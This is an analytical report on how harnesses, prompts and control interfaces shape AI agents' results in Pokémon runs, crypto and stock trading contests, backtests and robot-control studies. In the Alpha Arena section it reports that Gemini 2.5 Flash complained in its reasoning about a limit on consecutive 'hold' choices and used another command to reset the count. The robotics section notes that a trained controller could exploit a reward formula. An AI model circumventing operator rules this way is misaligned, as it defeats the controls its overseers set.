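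Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red in February 2025. The harness gave the model screenshots, some data from the game's memory, a tool for walking to a chosen spot and notes it could edit. The model had beaten three gym leaders in Anthropic's own tests, but on the stream it spent about three days in one cave.

In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an engineer outside Google. The harness turned the game's memory into text, marked which squares the character could walk on and kept a map of explored areas. The main agent could also pass mazes and boulder puzzles to separate copies of Gemini that had special instructions for solving them. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and a second run, in which the harness stayed the same throughout, took about 406 hours,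 according to Google's technical report on the model.

Gemini's success therefore doesn't show that it was better at the game than Claude. Much of Claude's trouble came from misreading the screen and getting lost, and Zhang's harness helped Gemini with both. Zhang warned viewers not to treat the runs as a comparison. The times are a poor measure because they depend on how quickly each model replies. Step counts can also mislead, because one harness may count a single button press as one step while another counts a whole walk across town as one.

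The extra help did not prevent false beliefs. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini spent a long time looking for a cup of tea that the player needs in a later remake but that does not exist in this game. Once the mistaken goal was in its summaries, Gemini kept returning to it.

OpenAI's models provide a better comparison because o3 and GPT-5 played Pokémon Red on the same stream in 2025. GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps, about a third of the 18,184 that o3 needed. Much of that improvement probably came from the newer model. But GPT-5's harness still read the game's memory and kept a map, so the run doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have finished with only screenshots, buttons and notes.

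### Changing only the harness

Changing the harness while keeping the model the same shows how much the harness contributes. In the most striking recent example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% with the standard harness to 99.9% with an adapted one. The adapted harness preserved the model's reasoning but, unlike Zhang's maze solver, contained no information about how to play. Evidently the model could work out the games, but the standard harness was discarding some of the model's reasoning.

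A richer harness helped much less in MerchantBench's online shop. It more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's orders but raised its final assets by only 29%, which closed about 7% of the gap to the human average. The extra tools were added together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

Prompt wording alone can greatly affect small models. In the test of commands for Dungeons & Dragons, fuller instructions raised the ordinary model's share of valid commands by 32 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two models on either prompt. A ranking of models that differ by 10 points may therefore mean little if each model had a different prompt.

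### Missing ability or ordinary training

People draw opposite conclusions from results like these. Some think that an agent that needs a page of instructions, a checklist and a supervisor lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Others point out that any employer gives a new worker the same help, and that nobody doubts a shopkeeper's ability to run a shop because they keep a written list of what the stock cost.

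The second view fits some kinds of help much better than others. Showing Claudius what it had paid for its stock gave it a fact, but it still had to set the price. The same is true of preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. But when Andon Labs told Luna to look up its attendance policy, a person had already done a large part of a manager's job by noticing the problem, realising that a rule applied and choosing when to act. Zhang's puzzle solvers fall somewhere in between, because Gemini did the reasoning but a person had identified which puzzles needed special instructions.

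The timing of the help also matters. A company can write a price-checking procedure once and use it for thousands of products. But if someone has to add a rule after every new kind of mistake, the rules record what people have learned about the business, and the agent may be no better prepared for the next unfamiliar problem.

Even a perfect experiment might not give the model and the harness separate shares of the credit. Suppose an office shop makes these weekly profits:

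| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$100 | −$70 |
| New model | −$60 | $80 |

Changing only the model adds $40, and changing only the tools adds $30. Changing both adds $180, which is $110 more than the separate gains combined, perhaps because the old model rarely opened the customer database. Project Vend reported only the equivalents of the old model with the old tools and the new model with the new tools. Results for the other two combinations would be needed to show whether its gains had this pattern.

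A test to distinguish between the two readings would fill in all four cells, with several runs in each. The designers would have to fix the instructions and tools first, then test with products, customers and problems they had not seen when they wrote the instructions. Human beginners should get the same instructions and tools, and the testers should count every intervention by staff. If the agent matched the beginners without staff rescuing it, the help would be equivalent to a worker's training. If it did well only on the kinds of problem covered by the instructions, while the beginners also coped with new ones, that would point to a missing ability.

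Andon Labs can already copy a real business's history up to a chosen moment and continue from there in simulation, which is part of what this test would need. It replayed a listener's request to one of its AI-run radio stations for a song associated with Nazi marches, 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Those trials compared models in the same situation. Replaying Luna's store from the day the employee was first late, with the same model but a different situation each time, would show whether a standing instruction to consult its own policies was enough or whether Luna needed a person to tell it when to consult them.

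## Trading in live markets

Anthropic's snack shop did better once its software showed the agent what each item had cost. A trading agent's harness can also show costs and balances, but it can't show where the price will go next, which matters most. Thousands of other traders are also trying to predict that, and their orders have already moved the price.

A trading agent may lose money because it trades badly, for instance by borrowing too much or paying needless fees. Like most professional investors, it may also trade competently and still fail to beat the market, because it has no information that the price doesn't already reflect.

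### One trade, from data to exit

In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six chatbots $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest named Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from start to finish.

The models traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can go *long*, which makes money if the price rises, or *short*, which makes money if it falls. Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, some standard indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account. The models received no news, and the only information they had about their earlier decisions was their open positions and their exit plans for them.

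On 19 October, with Bitcoin at $107,982, Claude forecast a rise and put its confidence at 0.72. It ordered 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, although its account held only $10,259. It could do this by using 20 times *leverage*, which meant putting up a twentieth of the position's value, about $3,350, and in effect borrowing the rest.

Claude also had to set an exit plan, which was to take its profit at $111,000, limit its loss by selling at $106,361, and abandon the trade if a momentum indicator fell below 40. The order went through at $108,026. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the harness prompted Claude 443 times, and each time it kept to the plan. Then the price hit the target and the position closed automatically, for a gain of 0.62 × ($111,000 − $108,026), or $1,844 before fees. This was a 55% return on Claude's stake from a 2.8% rise in the price of Bitcoin.

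The trade would have lost $1,032, a tenth of the account, if the price had fallen to the lower limit before reaching the target. A trader who always set the limit and target at those distances from the entry price would need to reach the target first 36% of the time to break even, excluding fees.

### What leverage and fees do to the stake

If the price changes by a fraction r, a position at leverage L gains or loses a fraction L × r of the stake. At 20 times leverage, a 5% move in the wrong direction costs 20 × 5% = 100% of the stake. In practice, the exchange *liquidates* (forcibly closes) the position before then, while some of the stake is left to cover the debt. Claude's liquidation price was $103,972, 3.8% below its purchase price.

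Leverage also multiplies fees, because exchanges charge them on the full position. Suppose the fee is 0.05% to open a position and 0.05% to close it. A round trip on $67,000 then costs $67, or 2% of the $3,350 stake. Fifty round trips would cost as much as the stake even if the price never moved. Without leverage, a round trip with the same stake would cost $3.35.

Fees dominated the results in Nof1's trial runs, where the agents kept taking tiny profits that didn't cover the cost of trading. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions, and introduced leverage. These changes gave the agents a better chance of earning back their fees but also made each mistake more expensive.

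### Alpha Arena's first season

The season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. All six models received the same instructions and data, and people did not intervene.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −62.7% |

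These balances follow from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, and they match the returns in a Chinese article, 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Nof1's own account has no final results because it came out before the season ended. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Those balances are the same for the top two models but differ by up to $1,261 for the others. GPT-5 is last in both versions.

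Claude made 38 trades and rarely went short, while Gemini made 238 and often did. Qwen3-Max traded only 43 times but took the largest positions, so it paid the most in fees, $1,654. Gemini's fees of $1,331 were less than a quarter of its loss, so most of the loss came from the trades themselves. Protos reports that all six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades. At 25%, a model's average gain on winning trades must be three times its average loss on losing ones to break even.

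Qwen reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and the same was true in trial runs. Nof1 found no apparent connection between confidence and results. This is a problem because the prompt included an instruction to base position sizes partly on confidence.

Small changes in the prompt also changed what the models did. An early prompt listed prices from newest to oldest and explained the order, but several models still read them from oldest to newest and mistook rises for falls. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. Models had trouble with their own plans too. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition that it later had trouble interpreting. A smaller Qwen model set a target for a 0.5% gain at the wrong price, identified the error, and held the position instead of taking its profit.

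In one variant of the harness, agents could choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's private reasoning included complaints about this rule, and the model used a different command to reset the count, then went back to holding. Some of what observers describe as a model's trading personality may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

On 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), an independent analysis, simulated a trader who bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often. The random trader did as well as the leading model roughly 10% of the time. At that rate, at least one of six independent random traders would do that well 47% of the time. The models' final results also looked no better than random trading.

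### Contests in stocks and currencies

Nof1's next four contests began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. The models switched to trading tokens that track US technology stocks, and each of the eight models received $10,000 per contest. One contest gave them news and memory, which the first season had lacked, according to ForkLog. Another stressed protecting capital, a third showed each model its rivals' results, and the fourth required high leverage.

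According to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor, six of the 32 results were gains, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results. It made 158 trades there, while a Qwen model with the same prompt made 1,418. Across all four contests, Grok gained 12.1%.

Nof1 has planned a second full season with web search, longer reasoning and its own models, but the season had not begun by 27 November 2026, according to 新浪网. Azhang told Bloomberg that simply giving a language model money to trade did not work yet. He thought models were good at research but not at weighting the many things that move a stock.

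In April 2026, researchers in Hong Kong began a similar test, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded major currency pairs, precious metals and a US stock index at live prices. They had the same tools and leverage settings, and chose their own strategies.

After six weeks, Qwen3.5 Plus was up 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 was down 15.1%. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also made money, GPT-5.4 and a GLM model roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 and a MiniMax model had substantial losses. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, compared with 500 to 800 for the three most profitable models. But Grok-4.1 Fast made only about 200 and wasn't among the leaders, so fewer trades didn't always mean higher returns. DeepSeek and Gemini also used fairly high leverage and had larger falls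 during the six weeks.

The ranking didn't match the school's own tests of reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that tests of knowledge and coding don't predict success in markets. They may be right, but six weeks of returns can't show it, because a ranking determined mostly by luck won't match any other ranking.

### How long a contest would have to last

Let μ be a trader's average yearly return above what cash would earn, and σ the standard deviation of the yearly return, a measure of how much it varies. The ratio of return to risk, known as the Sharpe ratio, is S = μ/σ. Over T years, chance moves the average by about σ/√T. The t-statistic, which expresses how far a result lies from zero in units of this chance variation, is therefore

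t = μ / (σ/√T) = S√T

Researchers usually want t to reach about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is a good long-run record, needs four years to reach 2. After 17 days, T is 0.047 and that trader's t is only about 0.2. To reach 2, a model would have needed a ratio above 9 in the first season of Alpha Arena, or about 6 in the six weeks of the Hong Kong study.

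The formula assumes that returns on different days are independent and equally variable. Highly leveraged returns vary more erratically than that, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky result even more likely. The formula still agrees well with the benchmark in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026). For runs of about a year, it gives a 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio that is 3.9 wide, the same as the typical width Wang measured. A model with a true ratio of 1 could easily show −0.5 or 2.5.

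Running eight models in four contests doesn't solve the problem, because all 32 accounts traded during the same two weeks. If technology stocks fall, every model that bought them loses money on them.

Rankings by return over short periods also change often. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices for 30 days in April and May. In one version of the test, pairs of models swapped places 21 times when ranked by return, but never when ranked by skill at using tools. Grok 4.20 made the most money in that version and had the lowest score for tool use. In another version, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.8%, although DeepSeek followed its trading rules much better.

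A loss over 17 days is likewise weak evidence that a model forecasts worse than chance. GPT-5's 63% loss is much stronger evidence that it took too much risk, because a trader with small positions and little leverage would be very unlikely to lose that much so quickly.

### Why backtests mislead

A *backtest* lets an agent trade through a replay of past prices, which can produce four years of results without a four-year wait. Backtests are prone to *lookahead bias*, meaning that decisions use information that was not available at the time. Language models add a special form of this bias because their training text may describe what happened next. For example, a model trained in 2026 can draw on accounts of the March 2020 crash instead of having to forecast it.

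Wang measured how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered about past stock movements. The model received the names of individual stocks and 20-day periods in 2022, without any market data, and estimated how each stock had moved. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be chance.

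News can also leak future information into a backtest. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the US stock market closes. A backtest that matches news to prices by date alone lets the agent act on this news at the 16:00 closing price, before the announcement. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and went short after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched to prices by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when it had to wait until the market next opened.

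Flaws are common in research on trading with language models. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) examined 91 papers, 75 of which included a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those did nothing to control for it. The papers came from one curated collection and were classified by language models, so these shares may not apply to the whole field. Zhang also sells research tools in this area.

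Even with sound data, researchers have to decide how simulated orders would have been filled. Many studies assume that every order fills completely at the closing price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) found that changing this assumption can change the models' ranking, especially in a short test with two volatile assets.

A model trading in a live market can't have memorized how prices will move. But a live contest can't be rerun, so a model released next year can't be tested under this year's conditions, and nobody can check whether the winner would win again or was just lucky.

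### Compared with buying and holding

A profit means little if the whole market went up, so Wang's benchmark compares agents with SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The benchmark isn't live, but it shows each headline only after publication, charges realistic trading costs, and hides company names and dates in half of its settings. Each of the six small and mid-sized models tested could hold up to ten of 56 large stocks, made a decision every fifth trading day, and could not borrow. The table shows average returns for four of the models when names and dates were hidden.

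| | January–November 2026 | 2022 (falling market) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Holding SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

The models earned less than SPY in 2026 and lost less than it in 2022 because they kept about half their money in cash. They weren't good at choosing when to hold cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. The trend-following rule, which used no language model, made more than any of them in both rising periods. Part of its 67.4% return came from the list of stocks, which Wang chose from companies that are large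 today. Holding all 56 equally would have returned 40.1% in 2020.

*Alpha* is an investor's return minus what they would have earned from the general market and from broad styles, such as favouring fast-growing companies. Across 91 runs, Wang found no statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Replacing the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same industry on the same day gave results about as good as the model's choices.

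The active models tended to buy companies with good news, but removing the news changed their returns by only 0.3 points on average, a difference well within chance variation. Prices probably reflected the news by the time the models traded.

A single run can't show much about skill here either. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. The evidence against alpha is stronger because it draws on 91 runs and more than 9,000 decisions, but it doesn't cover the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

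*Inside the Trading Loop*, by Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), reports a simulated account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, when SPY gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language model's advice, so its gain isn't evidence that the model trades well. The account also had larger losses along the way than SPY did, so part of the extra return came from taking more risk.

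### Mistakes that fixed rules could prevent

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their company ran for its users. This is the largest record of live trading by agents, and it lets readers examine how agents handle risk separately from how well they forecast.

In the first group, 3,505 agents traded volatile joke currencies with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each swap cost 2.3%, so 15 round trips would halve an account even if prices didn't change. The median account lost about half its value, and 16% made a profit.

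The second group traded perpetual futures from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Good traders borrow less when prices swing widely, because liquidation becomes more likely, but these agents used a median leverage of 5 in both calm and volatile markets. In the calmest markets, 0.7% of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 4.3% in the most volatile. These rates are probably too low, because the simulation liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. Liquidated positions were 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of gross losses.

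The agents also often failed to take profits. Of 6,400 positions, 43% were up at least 3% at some point in the first 24 hours, but almost half of those ended in a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that fixed exit points would have improved the result by 0.39% per position. This is a large improvement for a rule that requires no forecast, since the median position lost 0.33%.

Telling the agents to consider the risk of liquidation didn't help. In some trades, they calculated how far the price could move before liquidation, as instructed, but still took positions of the same size. These trades ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for trades where the agents skipped the calculation. Barton and colleagues think that agents did the calculation mainly when they were already trading aggressively. They propose having the software limit the order itself.

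However, agents can follow some written rules well. When Wang added an instruction to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its share in stocks by 30 points on average, and its largest fall from a peak shrank by 9 points. Unlike the liquidation rule, which required only a number, this instruction named an action to take. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, the average largest loss roughly tripled when agents could not see what they already held.

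The harness also influenced what the agents bought, because it showed them a list of the three coins that had risen most. They bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked coin, which had risen almost as much but was not on the list. The model had not analysed about 100 coins, though a developer might have assumed it had.

### Whether failing to beat the market counts against the models

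Better exits and smaller positions can prevent avoidable losses, but they don't help an agent predict which way the price will move. The agents in Barton's second group still showed no sign of an advantage in predicting direction, and fees accounted for only about a third of the total loss. When different leading models replayed 416 of the same situations, the quality of their decisions was statistically indistinguishable.

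This may reflect the difficulty of the task more than a weakness of language models. In a competitive market, prices quickly reflect what is publicly known, so a trader with the same public information as everyone else should not expect to beat the market. ThinkAdvisor notes that most actively managed funds also lag the market. It cites the blog Flat Circle, which reviewed 11 trading contests and found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

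Forecasting tournaments support this view. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between teams of the ten best AI forecasting bots and ten professionals, although the professionals scored 0.26 points higher per question. Matching the experts' accuracy is enough on a question about an election or a war, but a bot must be more accurate than the experts to profit in a market, because the price already reflects their forecasts.

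The objection doesn't excuse the heavy losses, because all the models could have chosen something as cautious as buying and holding an index fund, which matches the market without any forecasting skill. Barton's agents also did worse than human amateurs on the same exchange. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of the people. The people came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average, but the agents' simulated accounts also avoided some of the costs the people paid.

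Public contests may miss the trading agents that work. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the results of public bots have so far been indistinguishable from chance. The bots use a few prompts to attempt what funds do with large research teams, and many of the funds' methods have never been published for a model to learn from. Anyone who found a profitable method would have good reason to keep it secret, because the profit would disappear as rivals copied it.

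Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. If they did, it would still be unclear how much of the profit came from the model. The fund could test this by running a simple trading rule with the same data and software, then comparing the returns over several years.

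## How the control interface changes what a model can do with a robot

Trading agents all give much the same commands because a broker accepts only a few kinds of order, but a language model can control a robot in more varied ways. It can set the force of each motor, choose where the gripper should go, or tell ready-made software to walk forwards. The level at which a model commands a device is called the *control interface*. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models at Anthropic and found that success depended as much on the interface and the robot's body as on the model.

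### One instruction, five interfaces

Suppose a robot arm stands in a kitchen and its instruction is "put the plate on the stove".

At the lowest level, the model sets the *torque*, or turning force, of each motor. For an arm with seven joints, it must set seven torques many times a second. These torques have to hold the arm up against gravity, and they must change when the fingers touch the plate and again when the arm takes the plate's weight.

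One level up, the model moves the gripper. A command typically has seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the fingers. Ordinary robot software calculates the joint angles and drives the motors. The model still has to find the rim of the plate in camera images, lower the gripper over it, close the fingers, check that the plate has risen, and carry it to the stove.

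A capable model can move between these two levels by itself. When Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for joint angles in *Embo-Harness*, the model wrote them directly only about 30% of the time and otherwise tended to write code that calculated them from a gripper position. Success rates were between 43% and 48% with either kind of command.

The third interface is a program, which the model writes once and a computer runs as fast as the robot requires. A program for the plate might look up the plate's coordinates, move the gripper above them, descend, grasp, lift and release over the stove. It works only if other software can supply those coordinates.

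The model can also train a controller, a small neural network that learns by trial and error in a simulator. The model writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores each attempt, and the network learns to get high scores. The formula might give points for touching the plate, lifting it and setting it on the stove. If lifting earns too many points, the network may learn to hold the plate in the air instead of setting it on the stove.

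Finally, the model can steer a ready-made controller. For an arm, this is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains the method using Google's RT-2, from 2023. RT-2 received an image and an instruction, and produced numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, then RT-2 received a new image and repeated the process, often dozens of times per task. Google had trained RT-2 on more than 130,000 demonstrations by people who steered robots remotely. A language model that supervises a VLA can reword the VLA's instructions, accept the movement it proposes, or substitute another.

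In SayCan (2022), a language model planned with a fixed set of skills while a second, learned component scored how feasible each skill was (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, *RACAS*, 2026). In Code as Policies (2023), a model wrote programs that called the robot's own functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that those programs could do only what the functions allowed.

### The robots in Anthropic's study

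In July 2026, Berman and colleagues published tests of twelve models from five developers, including Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models had superseded all of them by December, so the scores reflect the state of the field in mid-2026.

The simplest tests were toy problems, such as balancing a pendulum or keeping a pinball in the air with two flippers. The researchers invented the pinball game so that it couldn't be in any model's training data. The full-sized robots in the simulator were a Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints; a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29; and a Franka Panda, a fixed arm with 7. The researchers also used a real Go2, the robot that people programmed with Claude's help in Anthropic's Project Fetch.

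On the toy problems, successive Claude models differed little on their first attempts. Newer ones did better mostly on later attempts, when they could revise an approach that had failed. Nearly all models did worse when they trained a controller than when they wrote one as a program, perhaps because training requires several interdependent choices. GPT-5.4 was the exception, and the only model that consistently trained a competent pinball player.

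### Commands that arrive too late

Balancing a legged robot in real time would take about one command every 12 milliseconds. Without extra reasoning, the models gave one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

A simple model of falling shows what this delay does. Treat the robot as a rigid pole standing on its tip, with its centre of mass at height l. If it starts with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean after t seconds is approximately

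θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(l/g)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 0.7 metres up, τ is about 0.27 seconds. A lean of 1° barely changes in 12 milliseconds, but it reaches 45° after about 1.2 seconds. The robot would be on the floor before the second command arrived.

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model generated each command for the toy problems and the legged robots. Their results for controlling motor forces therefore estimate what the models could do if they were hundreds of times faster. They did not pause it for the arm, which stays upright without commands.

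Even with the pause, the models mostly failed at the lowest level of control. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced by setting its motor forces but could not make it stand up. No model raised the humanoid from a collapsed position, although newer Claude models kept it balanced for longer when it started upright. Slow responses therefore can't fully explain the failures. A model also has to work out how dozens of joints should move together.

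A program avoids the delay because the model finishes its work before the robot starts to move. Programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote similarly good programs but were far worse than the Claude models at setting the forces directly, so a ranking based on one interface would have been misleading about the other.

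These successes were fragile. The simulator reset the dog between attempts, and only a few models ever got it to balance robustly on their first attempt. When the starting positions included the dog lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

### Moving the gripper directly

For the arm, Berman and colleagues took 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks that includes the plate and the stove. The model commanded the gripper's movements and, after each one, received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. It did not receive the objects' coordinates.

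Each model made 200 attempts, five per task, and success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes.

Newer models usually got further before they failed. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. But partial progress did not reliably predict success. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes.

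### Steering a robot that can already walk

Most commercial robot dogs have software that handles walking. With this software, the model only had to choose how fast the dog should move forwards, move sideways and turn, based on occasional images from a forward-facing camera. Berman and colleagues tested this setup on eleven navigation tasks and combined the results into a score from 0 to 100.

In the simplest task, the dog had to find and approach a table marked with a blue X. In others, it had to cross a maze, search behind obstacles for a red ball, or visit coloured circles in order. Some tested whether the model could keep track of the dog's position, for example by requiring it to return the dog to the start after all the markers had vanished. In another, the simulator gradually distorted the model's commands, and the model had to notice and compensate.

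Mythos Preview scored highest, at 54, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The models could complete simple trips but usually failed when they had to remember a layout or plan a whole route. In one task, the model received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write every command in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while other models needed more. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs, so they had probably learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan from a map.

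On the real robot dog, the researchers asked models to complete one loop of an office corridor using only the camera. Every model failed with every harness the team tried. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others acted as if they had already entered the next corridor, turned again and went the wrong way. Models that turned too far or not far enough often headed back the way they had come.

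Models also misjudged where things were in other runs. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards a glass door because the target table was reflected in it, and people had to stop the robot. Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to one side when it was directly ahead, and the dog caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. The team ran too few real-world trials to calculate success rates, but the errors resembled those in the simulator.

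### Why supervisors made a good controller worse

Berman and colleagues also paired each model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on the 40 arm tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every language model did much better this way than when it controlled the gripper without MolmoAct, but substantially worse than MolmoAct did on its own.

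The better a VLA already is, the harder it is for a supervisor to improve on it. Suppose the VLA alone succeeds in a share v of attempts. The supervisor spoils a share h of the attempts that would have succeeded and rescues a share r of those that would have failed. Success is then

v(1 − h) + (1 − v)r

which is higher than v only if r/h is greater than v/(1 − v). If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time, this threshold is 9. A supervisor that spoils one success in ten must rescue nine failures in ten just to break even.

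Mythos Preview was the best model at moving the gripper itself but a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It replaced MolmoAct's proposals too often, including many that would have worked.

But a model that accepts most proposals may not be judging them well, so the researchers added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as before, even though the proposals were now bad. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, but often couldn't find a movement that worked. Only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of these tasks, based on 36 attempts per model.

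Later tests with GPT-6 Astra fit this account. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) used ten two-armed tasks. The VLA π0.5 succeeds in about 16% of attempts at these tasks, according to published results, but it succeeded in 48% with GPT-6 Astra as its supervisor. GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 26%. On ten mostly simpler tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra did better alone (98%) than with the VLA (92%), and the VLA alone succeeded in 36% of attempts. Supervision still sometimes made the VLA fail where it would have succeeded alone. In one household task that involved setting up a mug for coffee, the VLA succeeded in three of five attempts alone and in none with a supervisor.

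Success also depends on how the two models share control. In 60 attempts per arrangement, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time alone and 96.7% when it revised each movement the VLA proposed. Success dropped to 58.3% when GPT-6 Astra chose at each step whether to act or hand over to the VLA. It handed over most of the movements even when the VLA was unreliable, the opposite of Mythos Preview's mistake.

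### What the models were missing

Berman and colleagues changed the models' inputs to find out what was limiting their performance. For the arm, the most useful change by far was adding a cursor. The model could place this small red X on the gripper camera's image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. All the other models also improved considerably.

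For navigation, a compass that gave the dog's heading in degrees helped every model. Colour-coded depth maps and images with every object outlined made little difference, and a camera behind the dog helped only some models. Depth maps contain the same kind of information as the cursor, but the model has to extract it from a picture, while the cursor and the compass each gave it a direct reading.

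Image quality also matters. The researchers replaced the arm's camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they had been getting little precise information from the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with them. In Wu and colleagues' later tests of GPT-6 Astra, removing the robot's wrist camera cut success from 65% to 30%, and sharper images raised it from 65% to 83%.

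Extra reasoning did little for most of the July models. It made no major difference to how well the Claude models controlled the arm, and it made newer models slightly worse on the toy problems. However, GPT-5.4 balanced legged robots better with more reasoning, and Mythos Preview's navigation score ranged from 40 to 54 depending on the reasoning setting. By October, extra reasoning usually helped. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) found that a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate on ten long LIBERO tasks from 9% to 33%, although Claude Opus 5 did worse at its highest setting than at its lowest.

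Forgetting was not the main problem for models controlling the arm. When Berman and colleagues cut the history during the tasks to the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some weaker models improved, possibly because a shorter history reduced context rot. The models were evidently relying on the last few movements and had learned little from the earlier ones. This result doesn't extend to the office loop, where a model has to remember which corridors it has already passed.

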